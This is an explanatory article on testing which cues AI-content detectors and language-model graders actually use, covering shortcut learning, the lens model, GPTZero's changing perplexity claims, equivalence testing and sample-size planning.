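# Testing whether safety classifiers and automated graders use the cues their developers claim

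## Why high accuracy does not show which cue a system uses

A safety classifier is a program that separates material that needs action from material that can pass, for example abusive comments from ordinary ones, or AI-generated pictures from photographs. An automated grader is a program, often a language model, that rates or ranks work in place of a person. The work may be a pupil's essay or another AI system's answer. Both kinds of program first produce a score, such as 0.83 or 7 out of 10. Whoever runs the program picks a cut-off that turns the score into a verdict, such as "flagged" or "pass".

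A classifier's accuracy depends partly on the cut-off used to turn its scores into verdicts. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran several detectors of AI-generated images on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them photographs. Each detector gives a picture a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "AI-generated". The best detector got 94.7% of its verdicts right at that cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.32, the value that worked best on those pictures, the same scores gave 97.0% correct verdicts.

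Developers often explain such a system by naming the cue it responds to. A cue is any measurable property of an input that a system might base its output on. Many of these cues are low-level statistics, which a program can compute without interpreting what the input means. For a text, one such statistic is how predictable each word is on average, given the words before it (researchers usually report this as perplexity). For an image, it might be the share of the image's energy in high spatial frequencies, which is roughly how much fine detail the image has. For a video, it might be how much the colour of a patch of skin changes from one frame to the next, from which some developers claim to recover a heartbeat.

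Suppose a developer claims that a detector catches generated images by a grid-like pattern in them. That claim has three parts. The first is that the pattern is present in the images, so an instrument can measure it. The second is that the pattern is predictive, meaning it appears more often in generated images than in photographs. The third is that the detector uses the pattern, meaning its score would change if the pattern changed and everything else stayed the same. A cue can be present without being predictive, as a picture's average brightness may be, or predictive without being used. For example, a detector that receives only pixels cannot use a file's name, even if the name reliably reveals which images are generated.

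Developers usually support a claim about which cue a system uses with an accuracy figure. High accuracy shows that the system responds to something that goes with the correct label in the test material, but it does not show what that something is.

### Ten invented images

Suppose four images are AI-generated and four are photographs, and a system could use either of two cues to tell them apart. One is a faint grid pattern in the image's frequency content. The other is the traces left by JPEG, a common file format that discards some detail to save space. In the first eight rows below, every generated image has the grid and no JPEG traces, and every photograph has JPEG traces and no grid. The last two rows are exceptions. System G flags an image if it has the grid, and System J flags an image if it lacks JPEG traces.

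| Image | What it is | Grid pattern | JPEG traces | System G | System J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | generated | yes | no | flag | flag |
| 2 | generated | yes | no | flag | flag |
| 3 | generated | yes | no | flag | flag |
| 4 | generated | yes | no | flag | flag |
| 5 | photograph | no | yes | pass | pass |
| 6 | photograph | no | yes | pass | pass |
| 7 | photograph | no | yes | pass | pass |
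| 8 | photograph | no | yes | pass | pass |
| 9 | photograph, never compressed | no | no | pass | flag (wrong) |
| 10 | generated, re-saved as JPEG | yes | yes | flag | pass (wrong) |

Both systems classify the first eight images correctly. Because their verdicts are identical, any figure an evaluator computes from them will be the same for both systems, and eight million more images with the same pattern would not change that. The systems differ on images 9 and 10, where System J flags an honest photographer and lets a generated picture through. Its accuracy drops to 80%, while System G's stays at 100%.

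Rules other than G and J also fit the first eight images. Two yes-or-no cues can combine in four ways, and those images contain only two of the four combinations. Either verdict is possible for each of the missing two, so four rules fit the eight images perfectly: go by the grid, go by the JPEG traces, flag if either sign points to a generator, or flag only if both do. The "either" rule and the "both" rule each get nine of the ten images right, but the "either" rule wrongly flags the photographer's image and the "both" rule misses the re-saved fake. With three cues that always agree, six combinations are missing, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit.

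Training can produce one of these rules without anyone having chosen it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position (the stars were always at the top right or bottom left). It did very well on new pictures of the same kind but no better than chance once the positions changed, so it had been using position. The article also describes a pneumonia detector for X-ray scans whose accuracy was surprisingly low at new hospitals. The model had learned to recognise hospital systems, for example from a metal token on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

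### Cue validity and cue use

Psychologists distinguished accuracy from cue use long before there were image detectors. Egon Brunswik studied how people judge what they cannot perceive directly, such as the true size or distance of an object, from signs that they can. He developed his lens model from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagram with the thing to be judged on the left, the judgement on the right, and the cues between them, like rays passing through a lens. The lines from the thing to the cues are "ecological validities", which measure how strongly each cue is associated with the truth. The lines from the cues to the judgement represent utilization, the weight each cue has in the person's conclusion. An arc over the top joins the judgement to the truth and represents accuracy, which is a separate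 quantity from any of the lines beneath it.

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, gave provisional validities for three cues to distance in photographs. Higher position in the picture correlated with real distance at about .6, the number of items lying between two objects at about .4, and brightness at about .2. These figures came from 75 measurements per cue in a dozen magazine pictures and do not depend on how anyone perceives the pictures. He wrote that utilization, the extent to which a viewer relies on a cue, may be small or absent where validity is considerable. It may also exceed validity, as he thought it probably did in many social stereotypes. Wolf (2005), in *Brunswik's original lens model*, quotes a later formulation that assigns validity to the environment and utilization to the organism.

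In an early clinical application of the lens model, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to inkblots (a 1955 study summarised by Kaufmann and colleagues). The median correlation between estimated and tested IQ was 0.47. This correlation, the accuracy arc, does not show which of the four factors a clinician relied on. Hammond analysed the two sides of the lens separately, relating the factors to tested IQ and to the clinicians' estimates.

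Applied to classifiers, cue validity is how well a cue predicts the correct label in a given population of inputs, and it changes with the population. Among the first eight hypothetical images, the absence of JPEG traces has a correlation of 1 with an image being generated. Among all ten, the correlation is 0.6, although neither system has changed.

Cue use should be defined as how much a system's output changes when the cue changes and everything else stays the same. This is stricter than the definition common in lens-model research, where investigators generally estimate utilization from correlations or regressions between cues and judgements. Real cues tend to be correlated with one another, so a system's judgements can correlate with a cue it doesn't use. For example, System J's verdicts on the first eight images correlate perfectly with the grid, even though changing only the grid has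 no effect on them.

A developer who finds the best predictor may not have found the cue the system uses. Brunswik did expect a well-adjusted organism to rank cues in its judgements roughly as they rank in validity. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* fits data from a learning task with a model in which people's use of cues moves toward the cues' validities over time. But people can also use cues in ways that mislead them. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* describes an earlier experiment whose participants relied on facial features in a way that made artificial faces seem more real.

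Neural networks depart systematically from Brunswik's ranking. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data sets with two features and varied how well each feature predicted the label and how easy it was to extract, which they call availability. When both features gave the right label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied on the more available feature even though it was the worse predictor. Adding layers increased the bias, and purely linear models were relatively free of it. The effect also appeared in simple pictures, where a standard image network relied more on the colour of a large circle than on the colour of a smaller square that predicted the label better. These toy data sets give no estimate of how often a deployed detector behaves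 this way, but they show that the cue that best predicts the label is not necessarily the one a network uses.

Finding a cue that would be sufficient for the task does not close the gap either. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. It would have been natural to conclude that the network had learned what "closed" means. Yet its accuracy fell to near chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines. They then looked for a simpler cue and found one in the loose end of a short line, visible within a window of 33 by 33 pixels. A second network, restricted to such windows, got close to 90% right. But the two networks failed on different variants of the pictures, which suggests that the original did not depend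 heavily on the loose ends. So there were two plausible accounts of the cue, each with a high accuracy figure behind it, and neither fitted the network well. (The researchers add, fairly, that failure on the variants does not prove that the network lacked the concept.)

Developers sometimes reply that they have looked inside the system, often by training a small extra classifier, called a probe, to read the cue from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the cue is present in the network. This is closer to showing use than finding the cue in the input, but the network may still not use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network trained to count black shapes. In its last layers, a probe could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the parts of the network that represented the shapes, yet replacing the activity there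 with activity from another image did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate on those parts, but the same replacement flipped the answer. The study covers only one network and synthetic images, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same general conclusion about probes.

### What a wrong account of the cue costs

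Research on image detection provides a real example close to the invented table. GenImage, a large benchmark for detectors, stored its photographs as JPEGs and its generated images as PNGs, a format that loses no detail. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compressed the generated test images, and detectors trained on GenImage misclassified many more of them as photographs. Compression might have destroyed real traces of the generator, so the researchers also tested photographs without JPEG compression, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.45% of these photographs correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.84% after light compression (quality 95) and 100% after heavy compression (quality 60), which shows that it was relying at least partly on compression.

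In this test, the detector wrongly flagged roughly one uncompressed photograph in five, but it did not flag the same photographs once they had been degraded. The people at risk of a false flag would therefore be those who submit the cleanest originals. A developer who believed that the detector responded only to traces of image generators would instead expect errors on photographs that resemble generated ones, perhaps heavily retouched portraits.

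Predictions about when a detector will fail also depend on which cue it is thought to use. Detectors that rely on the grid patterns left by generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, should do worse when a new family arrives. Grommelt and colleagues report that many did perform poorly on images from diffusion models, which leave different traces. A detector that relies on compression should fail much sooner, when a website re-saves the pictures people upload. The remedy also depends on the cue. When the researchers removed the differences in format and image size from the training data, accuracy across generators rose by more than 11 percentage points for two standard networks.

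Differences in image format can produce misleading results even when a detector has not learned them. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined detectors that are not trained on labelled examples. One of them appeared to improve on GenImage when the images were heavily compressed. Correcting for the format difference changed that trend but not the ranking of the methods, so format explained only some of the results.

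A detector can score well without researchers knowing which cue it used. The best detector in the face experiment by Singh and colleagues had an AUC of 0.9961, meaning that a randomly chosen generated face outscored a randomly chosen photograph 99.6% of the time. On 80 screenshots from another collection, its AUC was 0.4563, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.59 that includes chance (0.5). After a reviewer's question, the researchers found that the photographs and the generated faces had different JPEG settings, so the file header alone could separate them. The detector may have failed on the screenshots because they lacked a compression cue, or because it did not generalize from faces to a different kind of image. The researchers write that their results fit both explanations and that they cannot tell how much of the 0.9961 came from compression.

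The same problem arises when someone contests a single verdict. Suppose a photographer enters an uncompressed original in a competition and the Midjourney-trained detector flags it. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the detector's chance of flagging a generated uncompressed image and its chance of flagging a genuine one. With a false-alarm rate of 19.55%, the ratio cannot exceed about 5, even if the detector catches every uncompressed fake. An organiser who assumed a false-alarm rate of 1% from a near-perfect benchmark result would put it close to 100. For System J in the invented table, the ratio is exactly 1 because it flags every uncompressed image, real or generated. Its flag is good evidence that the file has never been through JPEG compression, but it doesn't help the organiser judge whether a camera took the picture.

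## Stating the claim and the result that would refute it

A developer might say that its text detector "spots writing that is too predictable". No test could refute that claim as it stands. If an evaluator finds that the score barely responds to predictability, the developer can reply that the test used an old release, a different measure of predictability or the wrong kind of text, or that predictability was only one factor among many.

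For a hypothetical detector, a testable version of the claim might read: "Release 4.2, given English student essays of 300 to 1,000 words, mainly uses perplexity, as language model M computes it over the first 512 tokens." This specifies the version of the system, the statistic and how it is computed, the population of inputs, and the form of the claim ("mainly uses"). Before they score anything, the developer and the evaluator should agree on all four and on the result that would count against the claim.

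### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. A token with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a token with a probability of 50% carries 1 bit and one with a probability of 25% carries 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* uses base e and natural logarithms instead, which gives the same number.

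Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The tokens carry 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, which is 7 bits in all and 1.75 bits per token. The perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity because such models mostly produce words to which other language models also assign high probability.

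One unlikely token can greatly change the perplexity of a short text. If the writer adds a misspelt word to which the model gives a probability of 0.001, the average rises to 3.39 bits and the perplexity to about 10.5. In a long essay, one such word would have little effect.

The computation also has settings that a developer's description rarely mentions. Hugging Face measured the perplexity of one model on one collection of text and got 19.44 when it cut the text into separate blocks. With overlapping blocks, which give the model more context for each prediction, the figure was 16.44. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, specify their version closely enough to repeat: the model is Llama 3.2 1B, each text stops at 512 tokens, and the first 50 predictions do not count. (They report the average before exponentiation, which ranks texts in the same order.)

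Burstiness is a looser term for how much perplexity varies within a document. Suppose the three sentences of one text have perplexities of 20, 30 and 40, and those of another have 5, 10 and 15. The standard deviation is 10 for the first text and 5 for the second, so the first looks burstier. But dividing each standard deviation by that text's mean gives 0.33 and 0.50, which makes the second look burstier. A claim about burstiness therefore cannot be tested until the developer supplies a formula.

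### GPTZero's changing account

GPTZero, which sells a detector of AI-written text, did much to popularize both statistics. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, dated 1 March 2023 on the GPTZero blog, co-founder Edward Tian called them the detector's first layer and one of its seven "indicators". In July, co-founder Alex Cui's *Deep Learning Model Updates* announced a model that combined the statistical approach with deep learning, in which a large neural network learns from labelled examples. Another deep learning model followed on 22 August, according to Cui's *GPTZero Improves with Diverse Data, Surpasses Competitor AI Detectors*. A month later, conference slides by Cui (2023) explained detection in four steps, none of which mentioned perplexity or burstiness.

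The company's help pages were slower to change. In the 11 September 2025 version of its support page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, GPTZero still stated that both statistics "are used by our detector along with several other features". In the 24 July 2026 version, it added a notice that it had stopped using both as of autumn 2023, when it moved to a deep-learning architecture. It also changed "are used" to "were used", but further down the page it still says in the present tense that the algorithm measures perplexity.

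The correction therefore came almost three years after the company had dropped the method. GPTZero had announced its move towards deep learning on its blog in 2023, and help pages often lag behind products, so the delay doesn't suggest bad faith. The date may not even mean that anyone reviewed the text in 2025, since a GPTZero support page about a December 2023 interface change has the same date.

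Still, an evaluator who took the claim from the support page in late 2025 would have tested an outdated description of the detector. If raising the perplexity of generated essays had left their scores unchanged, the result would have contradicted the page without revealing a fault in the detector. A second source might not have helped. *How AI Content Detectors Work To Check For AI*, an article by Adele Barlow on the company's site, reports the 2023 change near the top but later calls perplexity a key indicator of AI-generated text. The safest course is to ask the developer for a dated statement that names a release, and to save the version label with every score.

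One company name can cover several versions of a product. In GPTZero's technical report, *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested release 4.1b on English texts and release 3.7m on texts in other languages. The company now advertises release 5.0.

The claim must also specify which score it concerns. In December 2023, GPTZero began to give separate probabilities for "human", "AI" and "mixed", and it warned users that the AI probability might look lower as a result. Adam and colleagues also describe a later step that changes the network's low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" predictions to "human", to protect writers from false accusations. An edit could therefore change the network's raw output substantially without changing the score that users see, or the reverse.

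The population of inputs also matters, because the same edit may affect scores differently in different groups of texts. GPTZero describes a step that predicts whether a text's writer uses English as a second language and passes that prediction to the detector. An edit that simplifies vocabulary might then change the score both directly and by changing that prediction, and its effect could differ between essays by native speakers and essays by other people. A result from news articles would not settle a claim about either group's essays.

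### A formula, a trained network and a written instruction

How much an evaluator can learn without running a test depends on where the cue is supposed to enter the system. Sometimes the cue is a statistic that a programmer has written into the code. In *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a language model computes the log probability of a passage. A second model makes many slightly altered copies, for example by replacing short spans of words, and the first model scores those too. The program subtracts the copies' average log probability from the original's, adjusts for how much the copies vary, and compares the result with a cut-off. A large drop from the original to the copies suggests that the first model wrote the passage.

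Mitchell and colleagues state that the method uses only these log probabilities and the random alterations. Anyone can confirm this from the algorithm, which has no other inputs. But the score may still depend on topic, grammar or spelling, since all of these can change the log probabilities. The algorithm therefore confirms the claim only for the numbers that go into the formula. An experiment is needed to test whether the score uses only some property that a reader would recognise in the text.

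A developer's statement about which cues a trained network uses is a hypothesis, because nobody chose the cues and the code does not list them. GPTZero's notice that it "no longer uses" perplexity is presumably accurate about what its program computes. The network could still have learned something that closely tracks predictability, because predictability helps to separate the classes it was trained on. Al Ali and colleagues therefore distinguish explicit from implicit reliance on perplexity, and look for implicit reliance in correlations between detector scores and perplexity within each class. GPTZero keeps its architecture secret, so outsiders can only test for implicit reliance through inputs and outputs. Its feature for highlighting influential sentences doesn't remove this limitation. Adam and colleagues write that their removal experiments show these sentences to be at least correlated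 with the predictions, though not necessarily causal.

A language model used as a grader usually gets its criteria as a written instruction, such as "score the soundness of this proposal from 1 to 10". The instruction is easy to check, but it shows only what someone asked the model to do. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several models score research proposals using the same rubric. Switching from Mistral-Small 3.1 to version 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. The newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific justification for each one. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, its lists separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the older version's had. So the model could find the defects, but its scores barely reflected them, even though the instruction told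 it to score quality.

The wording of the prompt is also part of a grader's version. A paraphrase with the same meaning raised the spread of the newer model's scores from 0.31 to 0.53 and left the older model's spread unchanged. The collapse in spread also did not appear when the same two versions graded code reviews. A claim about a grader should therefore specify the model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the kind of work it grades.

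### Four forms of claim

Most descriptions of a cue amount to one of four claims, that the model "uses" it, "mainly uses" it, "uses only" it or "does not use" it. These claims predict different results, which can be compared using the class gap, the difference between the average scores of the two classes. If generated texts average 0.80 and human texts 0.20, the class gap is 0.60.

In the table below, removing the cue means changing it in generated texts until it reaches the level typical of human texts. Inserting it means making the opposite change in human texts. Both edits leave everything else the same. The "margin" is the smallest shift that the two parties agreed to count.

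| Claim | Prediction when someone removes the cue | Prediction when someone inserts the cue | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "uses" | score falls | score rises | both shifts lie within the margin, or go the wrong way |
| "mainly uses" | score falls by more than half the class gap | score rises by more than half the class gap | either shift is clearly below half the gap |
| "uses only" | score falls by the whole gap | score rises by the whole gap | another edit moves the score while the cue stays fixed, or a shift falls clearly short of the gap |
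| "does not use" | score stays within the margin | score stays within the margin | either shift is clearly larger than the margin |

An evaluator needs to test both removing a cue and adding it, because another cue can be enough to produce the same verdict. In the invented images, the "either" rule flags a picture if it has the grid pattern or lacks JPEG traces. Removing the grid from a generated picture without JPEG traces changes nothing, because the missing traces are enough for a flag, but adding the grid to a JPEG photograph changes the verdict. Under the "both" rule, which flags a picture only if it meets both conditions, removing the grid from the generated picture changes the verdict and adding it to the photograph doesn't. Both rules use the grid, but in each case one of the two tests would fail to show it.

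The threshold of half the gap for "mainly" is a convention. A developer might mean that the cue has more influence than any other, which could be true of a cue that accounts for only 30% of the gap. The evaluator would then have to test the rival cues too. Under either reading, the edit has to change the cue enough to test the claim. If typical perplexity is 12 for generated essays and 30 for human essays, an edit that moves an essay from 12 to 14 covers only a ninth of the distance, so a small shift in score would be weak evidence about whether the detector mainly uses perplexity.

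The claim that a system "uses only" the stated cue is the easiest of these to refute, because one other influential cue disproves it. It is also the hardest to support, because failed attempts to find another cue can't cover every cue that might matter. Developers would do better to avoid the phrase when the system is a trained network.

A claim that a classifier does not use a cue has to specify whether it is about the score or the verdict. Barlow writes that GPTZero's models are "designed to be indifferent to punctuation changes", which is a claim about the score, but then explains that adding or removing an em dash will not determine whether a text is flagged, which is a claim about the verdict. The verdict might stay the same after a large change in score if the text was far from the cut-off, and might flip after a tiny change if it was close. Adam and colleagues have material for a related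 test. They collected about 2,000 documents with bold text and another 2,000 with lists, and made a version of each without that formatting.

### Deciding what counts as no effect

A test that finds no statistically significant shift doesn't show that the system ignores the cue, because a small or noisy test will often miss a real effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for the phrase "no effect" and found it in 108 articles, almost all of which had inferred the absence of an effect from a non-significant result. In a very large test, even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a 2026 study of language models' reports about their own computation, notes this problem with its own sample of more than eleven thousand paired trials.

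An equivalence test deals with both problems. Since no experiment on a sample can show that an effect is exactly zero, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the size below which an effect counts as negligible. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a shift at or below the negative margin and a shift at or above the positive margin. The cue's effect counts as negligible only if the data rule out both. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that this is the same as checking whether a confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins. If each test has a 5% error rate, the evaluator should use a 90% confidence interval.

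The evaluator should choose the margin based on how a shift of that size would affect people. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example in which researchers use 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale because patients begin to report feeling slightly better after a change of that size. For a detector, the evaluator could count how many honest essays score just below the cut-off. If 4% of all honest essays score within 0.03 below it, an upward shift of 0.03 would newly flag 4% of honest writers.

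A known difference can also be used to set the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models whose results looked alike and set its margin at 5 percentage points, because a neighbouring group of models differed from them by 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers could see whether the conclusion depended on the choice. When there is no such guide, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably detect. That is reasonable for exploratory psychology but a poor basis for a safety claim, because the developer with the smallest sample would get the widest margin.

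Some researchers report the smallest margin their data support instead of choosing one. Zhang and Yang, for instance, gave both versions of a grader the same background facts and could rule out that this changed the gap between the versions by 0.143 standard deviations or more. Reporting the
 result this way is useful to readers who have different margins in mind, but it does not settle whether a developer's claim is true unless someone has already specified how small the effect must be.

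### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that a detector of AI-generated essays mainly uses low perplexity. The average scores of generated and human essays differ by 0.60. An evaluator makes a second version of each of 400 generated essays, raising its perplexity to the level typical of human essays and changing as little else as possible. Before scoring them, the developer and evaluator agree that "mainly" means the average score moves toward the human average by more than 0.30, half the gap, and that a shift of less than 0.03 is negligible.

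The evaluator subtracts the score of each edited essay from the score of its original. The 400 differences have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean, is 0.15 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.0075. The mean is 2.7 standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.035.

The claim that the detector uses perplexity is not refuted, because the shift goes in the predicted direction and the interval excludes zero. The claim that it mainly uses perplexity is refuted, because that required a shift of more than 50% of the class gap. The observed shift is about 3% of the gap, and the top of the interval is less than 6%. The claim that it uses only perplexity is refuted for the same reason. The opposite claim, that the detector does not use perplexity, remains undecided because the 90%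 interval, from about 0.008 to 0.032, extends just beyond the agreed margin of 0.03.

If the agreed margin had been 0.05, the whole 90% interval would have been inside it. The effect would then have been distinguishable from zero but negligible, which is one of the four possible outcomes Lakens lists. A developer who said that the detector uses perplexity and a critic who said that perplexity makes no practical difference would both be right. The evaluator should therefore report the size of the shift, not only a verdict.

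Pairing each essay with its own edited version matters a great deal here. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 in each version, and each essay's two scores correlate at 0.82. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the evaluator had compared 400 original essays with edited versions of 400 other essays, the standard error would have been about 0.018, and the same shift of 0.02 would have been indistinguishable from zero.

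The average can also hide variation between essays. If the differences follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.15 means that the scores of about one essay in twenty moved by more than 0.30, some up and some down. Part of this could be noise in the detector's scoring, which the evaluator can measure by scoring the same essays twice. If repeated scores are always identical, the variation comes from the edits. The edits may have changed more than perplexity, or perplexity may matter a lot for a few essays. A "does not use" claim should therefore limit the share of large individual shifts as well as the mean.

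Scores near 0 or 1 create another difficulty, because large changes in a classifier's evidence can barely move them. In log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers add up their evidence, a fall from 0.999 to 0.990 is as large as a fall from 0.50 to about 0.09. If most generated texts score above 0.99, the evaluator should ask for the log-odds or the raw output, and choose the scale before seeing the results.

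### How many pairs a test needs

The number of pairs depends on the claim. These figures assume the same standard deviation of 0.15 and come from standard approximations like the one Lakens gives.

| What the test should show | True mean shift | Pairs for an 80% chance of showing it |
|---|---|---|
| the shift is below 0.30, so "mainly uses" is false | 0.02 | fewer than 10 |
| the shift is above zero | 0.02 | about 440 |
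| the shift is within 0.03 of zero | 0 | about 215 |
| the shift is within 0.015 of zero | 0 | about 860 |
| the shift is within 0.03 of zero | 0.02 | about 1,390 |

A handful of essays can thus be enough to refute a very exaggerated claim, although so few would be a poor sample of any population. Showing that a cue has almost no effect takes far more essays, and halving the margin quadruples the number. The worked example left "does not use" undecided because, as the last row shows, 400 pairs are too few to establish that a shift is negligible when it lies that close to the margin, though the true shift may well be negligible.

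These figures also assume that the pairs are independent. Ten edits to each of 40 essays make 400 pairs, but the ten edits to one essay will probably give similar results, so they carry less information than ten separate essays would. Zhang and Yang account for this by resampling whole proposals when they compute their intervals.

The evaluator should fix the number of pairs in advance and not stop early because the result looks good. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies with no real effect in which the researcher checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first significant result. Of these studies, 37.6% reported an effect, although the nominal false positive rate was 5%.

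Testing a claim about a way of training detectors, rather than about one trained detector, requires more training runs. More texts do not help, because training the same network again from a different random start can produce a different model. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods with two runs each. The methods' AUCs differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 could not confirm that they performed alike. With so few runs, the test had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method. Scoring 4,000 pairs of documents with a single release would therefore not establish a developer's claim that a training method stops detectors from using formatting.

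## Measuring association before changing anything

Once a claim is specific enough to test, the easiest test doesn't require editing any texts. The evaluator takes texts the detector has already scored, computes the claimed statistic for each, and checks whether the two rise and fall together. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when the score and the statistic have no straight-line relationship.

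The evaluator should compute the correlation between the detector's score and the cue separately for human and generated texts. If the evaluator pools the two, an accurate detector's score will correlate with any valid cue, even one the detector doesn't use, because the score and the cue both differ between the classes. Perplexity is a valid cue. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, found that low perplexity alone separated language models' answers from human ones with an AUC of about 0.91.

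A pooled correlation can make a detector appear to use a cue that it ignores. Al Ali and colleagues measured entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, in Czech newspapers, magazines and books, and in continuations of those texts by the language model GPT-4o. Mean entropy was 2.14 for the generated texts (standard deviation 0.29) and 3.30 for the human texts (standard deviation 0.27). If entropy follows a bell curve in each class and the classes are equally large, an "entropy-only" detector that flags every text below 2.7 would be right 98% of the time, and its verdicts would correlate with entropy at −0.91. An "entropy-blind" detector with the same error rate in each class, but whose errors are unrelated to entropy, would have a pooled correlation of −0.86 (both correlations are the author's calculations). Either correlation would look like strong evidence that the detector uses entropy, but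 within each class the entropy-blind detector's correlation is zero.

Published correlations often pool the classes that a detector is meant to separate. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took abstracts of research papers, had a language model write three new versions of each, and scored all four with the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero. For papers from 2023 to 2025, Pangram's scores correlated at 0.35 with the share of academic vocabulary and at 0.34 with the share of long words. They warn that these figures mix originals with rewrites and do not show causes. When they averaged the four versions of each paper, the correlations fell to 0.15 and 0.07. Each average includes one original and three rewrites, so averaging cancels the difference between the classes. That difference therefore probably accounted for much of the association.

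### TOEFL essays and the perplexity explanation

The belief that text detectors rely on perplexity comes in large part from one early study. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of the American essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

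The explanation was that people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words, which makes their text easier for a language model to predict. The comparison between the two groups is weak support for this, because the writers also differed in age, schooling and task. Better support comes from comparing the TOEFL essays with each other. The 18 that every detector flagged had clearly lower perplexity than the other 73, and humans wrote all 91, so the association holds within one class. Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite the essays with richer vocabulary. This raised perplexity and lowered the false positive rate to about 12%, but a rewrite by a language model can change much more than perplexity.

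The explanation is plausible for the detectors of early 2023. Most of the seven were built on GPT-2, an older language model, and the study also used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, so its perplexity scores were probably close to what the detectors computed. The conclusion was then applied to detectors in general. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford, where the study was done, quoted the study's senior author, James Zou, as explaining that detectors "typically score based on a metric known as 'perplexity'".

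A detector's false positive rate for non-native writers does not reliably show whether it uses perplexity. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) contrasts the TOEFL result with a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for Graduate Record Examination essays and included perplexity among the features. The detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, and the researchers found no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native writers.

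### Three kinds of detector on Czech texts

Al Ali and colleagues tested the perplexity explanation in another language, Czech, with newer detectors. Their main collection paired a sample of the Czech National Corpus, published between 2009 and 2019, with continuations generated by GPT-4o. They added Wikipedia and news articles with generated counterparts, 450 essays by learners of Czech, 450 by native pupils, and abstracts of university theses from before and after ChatGPT. They also included two sets of 29 essays each, one by proficient non-native speakers and the other by native speakers aged 16 to 18.

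The learners' essays had higher entropy than the native pupils' (3.48 against 3.19), the reverse of the English pattern. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but spelling and grammar mistakes make it less so. The researchers suggest that mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because its word endings are more complicated.

They then tested three detectors. The first was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from the individual words in a text regardless of their order. The second was RobeCzech, a Czech language model that they trained further to label texts as human or generated. The third was Plagramme, a commercial product whose workings are secret. Each was right on at least 97% of held-out texts from the main collection, and none showed a consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech.

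Within each class, every detector's average correlation between entropy and score across the collections was negative, but no stronger than 0.2. Plagramme wrongly flagged 23.1% of the original TOEFL essays and none of the American pupils' essays, yet its scores had almost no correlation with entropy (between 0 and 0.04). The researchers conclude that the detectors "do not largely depend on the entropy". In the abstract, they go further and say that contemporary detectors work without relying on perplexity.

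### How weak a correlation the cue itself can produce

To judge a correlation of 0.2, an evaluator needs to know what correlation the claimed use would have produced. For an accurate detector, that correlation is surprisingly small, so 0.2 does not necessarily indicate near-independence.

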